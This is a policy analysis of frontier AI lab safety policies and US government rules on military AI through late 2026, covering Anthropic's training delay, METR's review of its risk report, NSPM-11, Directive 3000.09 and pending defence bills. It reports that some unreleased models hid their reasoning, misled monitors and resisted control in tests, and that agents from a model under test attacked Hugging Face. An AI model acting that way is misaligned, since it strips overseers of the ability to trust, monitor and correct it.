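### Anthropic's delay and its faster progress

On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. If so, the delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses, which followed failures.

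Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks substantial, because the leading American labs are often only a few months apart. By Raschka's measure, six weeks is nearly half of China's lag in released models. Anthropic accepted the delay nine months after saying that it could not promise to pause alone. The February policy had removed an obligation, but the company could still choose to slow down.

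However, METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that AI's help with research was a large part of the reason. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR studied about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed staff. The estimate may apply only to tasks that are easy to grade. Anthropic delayed only one stage of one model, but if the estimate is right, even a lab that stopped all work for six weeks would make as much progress in a year as it would have made in about 92 weeks at the earlier rate.

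METR's finding also suggests which safeguards the February change may have removed. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would then have needed security good enough to stop theft by states, and might have had to pause without it. Under the February policy, crossing the threshold brings public goals, monitoring and outside review. It is uncertain whether Anthropic has crossed it, because METR's comparison starts in 2024 and the policy's starts in 2018. Anthropic has also revised the threshold since February.

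### METR's review and the fears of staff

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that misalignment in the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. It considered whether the models might have hidden abilities or unwanted goals, and whether monitoring would catch them if they acted on those goals.

METR published a review of this argument on October 20. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version suggested to METR that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

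The review shows a benefit of the new policy, which gave outsiders a detailed argument to criticise. The danger it identifies is that if the models' limited ability keeps the risk low, that protection will weaken as they improve, and METR thinks they are improving twice as fast as before.

On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies could safely release their strongest models, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, some of these models had hidden their reasoning or given monitors misleading explanations, and were at times impossible to control in tests. Some insiders thought the companies could fix these problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models.

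Two dozen anonymous sources cannot show how common these views are among thousands of employees, but some people have said similar things on the record. Altman said in August that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and wrote that the labs "aren't being nearly careful enough", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. A researcher quoted in September by Fortune (2026) said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

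Some employees want to keep future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Anthropic is right about internal use, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a model that was being tested. A competing lab also has a reason to use its best model internally, because the model can help build the next one.

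### Internal use and military versions

The frameworks now cover part of this internal use. Anthropic's risk reports include internal models that could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Its August report covered an unreleased "Model 2", which staff used "heavily" for coding, agentic work and producing data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). OpenAI's reviews apply to staff use as well as release.

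The documents labs write to comply with the law are narrower. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal models only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. Anthropic's equivalent contains no binding rules on internal deployment, according to a critic quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

Whether the commitments cover military versions is even less clear. Anthropic's 2025 policy had two rules that could have applied to Claude Gov once a model needed the stronger protections, though it did not mention the Pentagon. Anthropic could offer trusted users a version with fewer safeguards only if other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, gave equivalent assurance. It also had to document how a model running on a partner's systems would meet the standard. That would have been difficult for Claude Gov, because Anthropic cannot see the prompts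 or the risk scores.

In the February 2026 policy, Anthropic commits to covering public models and some internal ones in its risk reports. Claude Gov falls into neither group because Anthropic supplies it to outside customers but not to the public. An officer at the company must still check major contracts against the policy. The policy refers directly to government use only once, in a remark that the threshold for sabotage by AI may "down the line" apply to government systems. OpenAI's three stages are research, staff use and external release, and a Pentagon deployment would presumably count as external.

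Even if Anthropic's safety policy fully covered military use, it would not address most of what can go wrong there. The policy concerns catastrophes such as threats to human survival, and leaves other harms to Anthropic's usage policy, whose terms the Pentagon negotiates. An AI summary that leads an officer to approve the wrong target would not cross any of the safety policy's thresholds. The February version also dropped references to cyber operations, yet six weeks later Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability.

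## Government rules on military AI from June to December 2026

The labs' safety policies barely cover military use, so most limits on it come from the government. In June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security and ordered the Pentagon to revise its policy on autonomous weapons. Congress then worked on two defence bills with rules for military AI, and in September leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House.

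### The June memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is a presidential instruction to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that do national security work. A copy of the White House text is dated June 5, but *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) gives the date as June 6.

Trump told the agencies to make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available" to national security staff "without delay". The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days, until October 3, to change their purchasing so they could quickly bring in new models from several suppliers. This extended the aim of Hegseth's January order to the intelligence agencies, but without its 30-day target. Trump blamed earlier administrations for relying on single suppliers, although Claude was still the only frontier model on classified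 networks 13 months into his term. He also wrote that America's competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight, a claim often used to argue for faster deployment.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The wording leaves unclear whether government approval would permit all of these actions or only material changes.

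Claude Gov already met most of this requirement, because Anthropic has no access to a deployed model. The requirement may be a bigger problem for OpenAI, which supplies its models only through the cloud and controls filters that can block a request. An official could describe such blocking as preventing use.

Agency heads must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The requirement also covers subcontractors, and Claude reached the Pentagon through Palantir. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year but must report each one to two White House advisers.

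Klare reads the order as a mandate to end contracts with restrictions the government has not approved. The text is less direct, since it does not mention usage policies. A lab could argue that a written ban on mass surveillance gives it no technical ability to stop anything, as the California court found in Anthropic's case. But the agency would decide whether to accept that argument, and the memorandum gives companies no right to enforce its terms in court. A lab that wants to keep its contracts therefore has reason to avoid such limits, even if the text does not clearly forbid them.

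Trump required "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing and validation. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had until October 3 to submit standard testing methods to the White House for review. The memorandum sets no minimum test result that a model must achieve before staff can use it. It calls for an AI test range if Congress funds it.

The memorandum bans "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The ban on unlawful surveillance repeats existing law, and Anthropic's main worry was surveillance that current law permits. The privacy group EPIC made a similar complaint in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accusing the White House of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

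### What changed from the Biden memorandum

Trump's memorandum replaced NSM-25, which President Biden issued in October 2024. Biden also wanted agencies to adopt AI faster, but a framework published with his memorandum set specific limits.

| Subject | Biden, 2024 | Trump, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing of frontier models | Civilian government testers, with labs taking part voluntarily | National security agencies, with requirements written into contracts |
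| Forbidden uses | A detailed list, which included removing humans from critical steps in decisions to use nuclear weapons | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| High-risk uses | Risk assessment and testing before use, with waivers available | A general duty to test, with details left to later policies |
| Control by suppliers | No comparable rule | No power to disable or secretly alter a system in use |

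Trump rescinded the earlier memorandum and its "associated guidance", which ended the detailed list. He ordered a replacement policy for AI in national security systems, due by September 3. He also ordered a classified annex, so some of the current limits may be secret.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first, while Klare sees a more cautious administration. They use different starting points for comparison. The memorandum has fewer specific limits than Biden's rules, but it emphasises testing more than Trump's AI plan of July 2025, which treated regulation mainly as an obstacle to winning a race with China.

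### Two former officials' assessments

The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published assessments by Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer. Horowitz ran the Pentagon office that worked on the 2023 version of the department's autonomous weapons policy.

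Nguyen argues that the government depends on technology it did not build and cannot replicate, so it has to influence its suppliers through contracts and develop its own ways to check what they sell. In his view, the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards, so an agency tests a system before deployment, monitors it in use and can disconnect it when something goes wrong. But he thinks the memorandum leaves open who decides which uses are lawful, and he wants Congress to settle that.

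The text supports Nguyen's claim that Trump asked for both speed and safeguards, but it does not make either depend on the other. Faster purchasing and standard testing methods had the same deadline, so an agency could speed up its purchases before agreeing on how to test the models. The Pentagon also has fewer people to oversee testing than it did before Hegseth cut its independent test office.

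Horowitz sees "more continuity than change". Experts from both parties have long argued that human commanders should remain responsible for how they use AI. He thinks the memorandum's language on accountability would be a meaningful step if officials took it seriously, but he questions whether anyone trusts this White House to do so, given its view of executive power. He also asks how the United States benefits from losing access to Anthropic's talent and technology.

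A GAO survey gives some support to Horowitz's doubt about implementation. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), GAO questioned officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the ten systems identify targets. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage. But the principles come from a 2021 memo, which review director Alissa Czyz said is "not a department instruction".

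### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023), although people often describe it as a ban on weapons that can kill without a human decision.

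The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. A commander might exercise that judgement by deciding when and where to launch a weapon whose behaviour is well understood.

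Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the military fields them. They must also pass a legal review and realistic tests. Some defensive systems, such as supervised guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, are exempt from the senior officials' review. In an urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive that review but not the legal one. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires waivers to be reported, but reporting a waiver does not stop the weapon from going into use.

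Emil Michael, whose job includes getting new technology to troops quickly, holds one of the three posts whose approval a weapon needs before development.

The directive leaves a large gap for frontier models because it covers weapons, and a model that summarises intelligence or ranks targets for an officer is usually not a weapon under its definitions. The senior review therefore probably would not have applied to Claude's work in Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat software as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike.

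### The overdue revision

Trump gave the Pentagon until September 3 to revise the directive and told it to review the new version every year. The revision was still pending on July 24, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). No new version seems to have appeared by early December, which would leave the 2023 version in force.

The delay does not show whether the Pentagon plans to tighten or loosen those rules. The law firm Crowell's note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) warned in June that the revision could radically change the American approach to AI warfare. Horowitz thought an update made sense because the technology had changed, but said everything depended on its content.

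In April the Pentagon approved a new doctrine on choosing targets but did not publish it. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's account in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A chapter on the future foresees a shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

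The doctrine chapter cites rivals' expected progress as a reason to remove people from decisions, which is an example of race dynamics in an official document. The chapter is about the future and does not approve any weapon. It also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

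### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, with some of the same powers as the Army or Navy to buy equipment and train people.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of November 30 that set the timetable. The planners would discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by December 31, and the Pentagon would send Trump its choice of commander by January 7. The command should begin operating by October 1, 2027. Its approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable unmanned systems and to win "the cost exchange", meaning that American drones should cost less than what the enemy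 loses or spends to stop them.

Congress must pass a law to create the command. If it does not, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. He could probably set up much of the organisation this way, but without the full powers he wants.

The new command is only loosely connected to the frontier labs, because most of its work concerns cheap drones, many of which do not need a large language model. It could still increase demand for the labs' products, since xAI and OpenAI both took part in the Pentagon's contest for drone-swarm software. Because its mission is to build quickly, the command would also be an influential advocate for speed when officials review an autonomous weapon. Directive 3000.09 would still apply to its weapons.

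### The defence bills

Congress can turn Pentagon policy into law through the defence authorisation act it passes each year. The bills for the 2027 fiscal year would go further than the 2026 act, which, according to the Institute for Law & AI, already requires both a committee of senior officials to set policy on advanced AI and a standard way of assessing the models the Pentagon uses.

| | Senate committee's bill | House bill |
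|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Puts the Pentagon's review process into law, with standards for testing and human control | Orders the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 |
| AI that advises on targets | Covers "AI capabilities" as well as weapons | Requires guidelines for systems that plan operations, develop targets or recommend attacks |
| Prohibited uses | Launching nuclear weapons, using lethal force without appropriate human judgement, monitoring people in the United States | Leaves more to the Pentagon |
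| Faster adoption | A department-wide system for deploying AI agents | A framework for deploying new models rapidly |

Two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, wrote most of the Senate text, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses. That would help investigators after a strike like the one in Minab, where outsiders still cannot tell what the software recommended.

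But the bill directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy rather than slow down. The Office of Senator Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) describes the policy as a response to an "urgent strategic imperative" and says human oversight should increase with a system's risk. Liang writes that the ban on domestic monitoring is less specific than several other Democratic proposals.

Putting these rules into law would also stop Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board from waiving them. But the bill relies on the Pentagon's independent test office to check that systems work against adaptive enemies, and the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Without enough testers, a legal duty to test could cause long delays or superficial tests.

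The House bill gives officials more freedom, but it directly covers software like Maven. It applies to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. If the final act combined this scope with the Senate's testing standards, it would close much of the gap in Directive 3000.09.

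Neither bill was law in early December. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July. The Senate had failed to open debate on its version a week earlier, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise in November. Only the Senate's version would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems, and the chair of the House committee has cast doubt on the idea, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

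Both bills expire on January 3, 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, so the language he co-wrote would have a good chance of returning. But Congress usually finishes the defence act in December, so starting over could leave the Pentagon without these rules for most of 2027.

### The White House accord

AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump on September 29. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are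 due by January 31, 2027.

The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. That could work if the auditors spend the month preparing, but a company could choose an auditor before anyone knows how demanding the audits will be. It is unclear whether the audits will cover models supplied to the Pentagon. If they do, auditors will need security clearances and access that even the labs sometimes lack.

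A common deadline could still reduce competitive pressure, because all six labs have now promised to hire auditors at the same time and none would bear the cost alone. The White House has not announced a legal penalty for breaking the promise, so the effect depends on publicity and on each company's fear of harsher rules.

### Which rules can delay a deployment

| Rule | Force in early December 2026 | Power to delay |
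|---|---|---|
| June memorandum | Binds agencies, but outsiders cannot enforce it in court | Indirect, through tests that agencies design |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binds the Pentagon, with exemptions and waivers | Strong for most autonomous weapons, little for chatbots or targeting advice |
| Responsible AI principles | Guidance | None of their own |
| 2027 defence bills | Not yet law | Potentially strong, because the Pentagon could not waive statutory tests |
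| White House accord | Voluntary | Only if a company decides to wait |

Trump's June executive order on reviewing models before release is also voluntary for the labs. Of the rules in the table, only Directive 3000.09 gives officials a clear way to stop a system before it goes into use, but the directive does not apply to most of what the frontier labs have supplied so far.

Ordinary rules on software and security have more effect on those products, though debates about autonomous weapons rarely mention these rules. Security checks helped keep ChatGPT off GenAI.mil for months. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since September 8, that requires a person to review and approve AI-written changes to code that affects safety or security.

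Hegseth has also made it harder for officials to turn down defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, his September 28 memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need. An official who rejects a request must send a signed explanation to a central task force, while systems that seem low-risk in tests can get interim approval before their paperwork is complete. This is reasonable for a base under drone attack, where waiting can get people killed. If the Pentagon applied the same approach to AI that recommends targets, reviewers would have to justify their caution before they had enough evidence to know whether it was needed.
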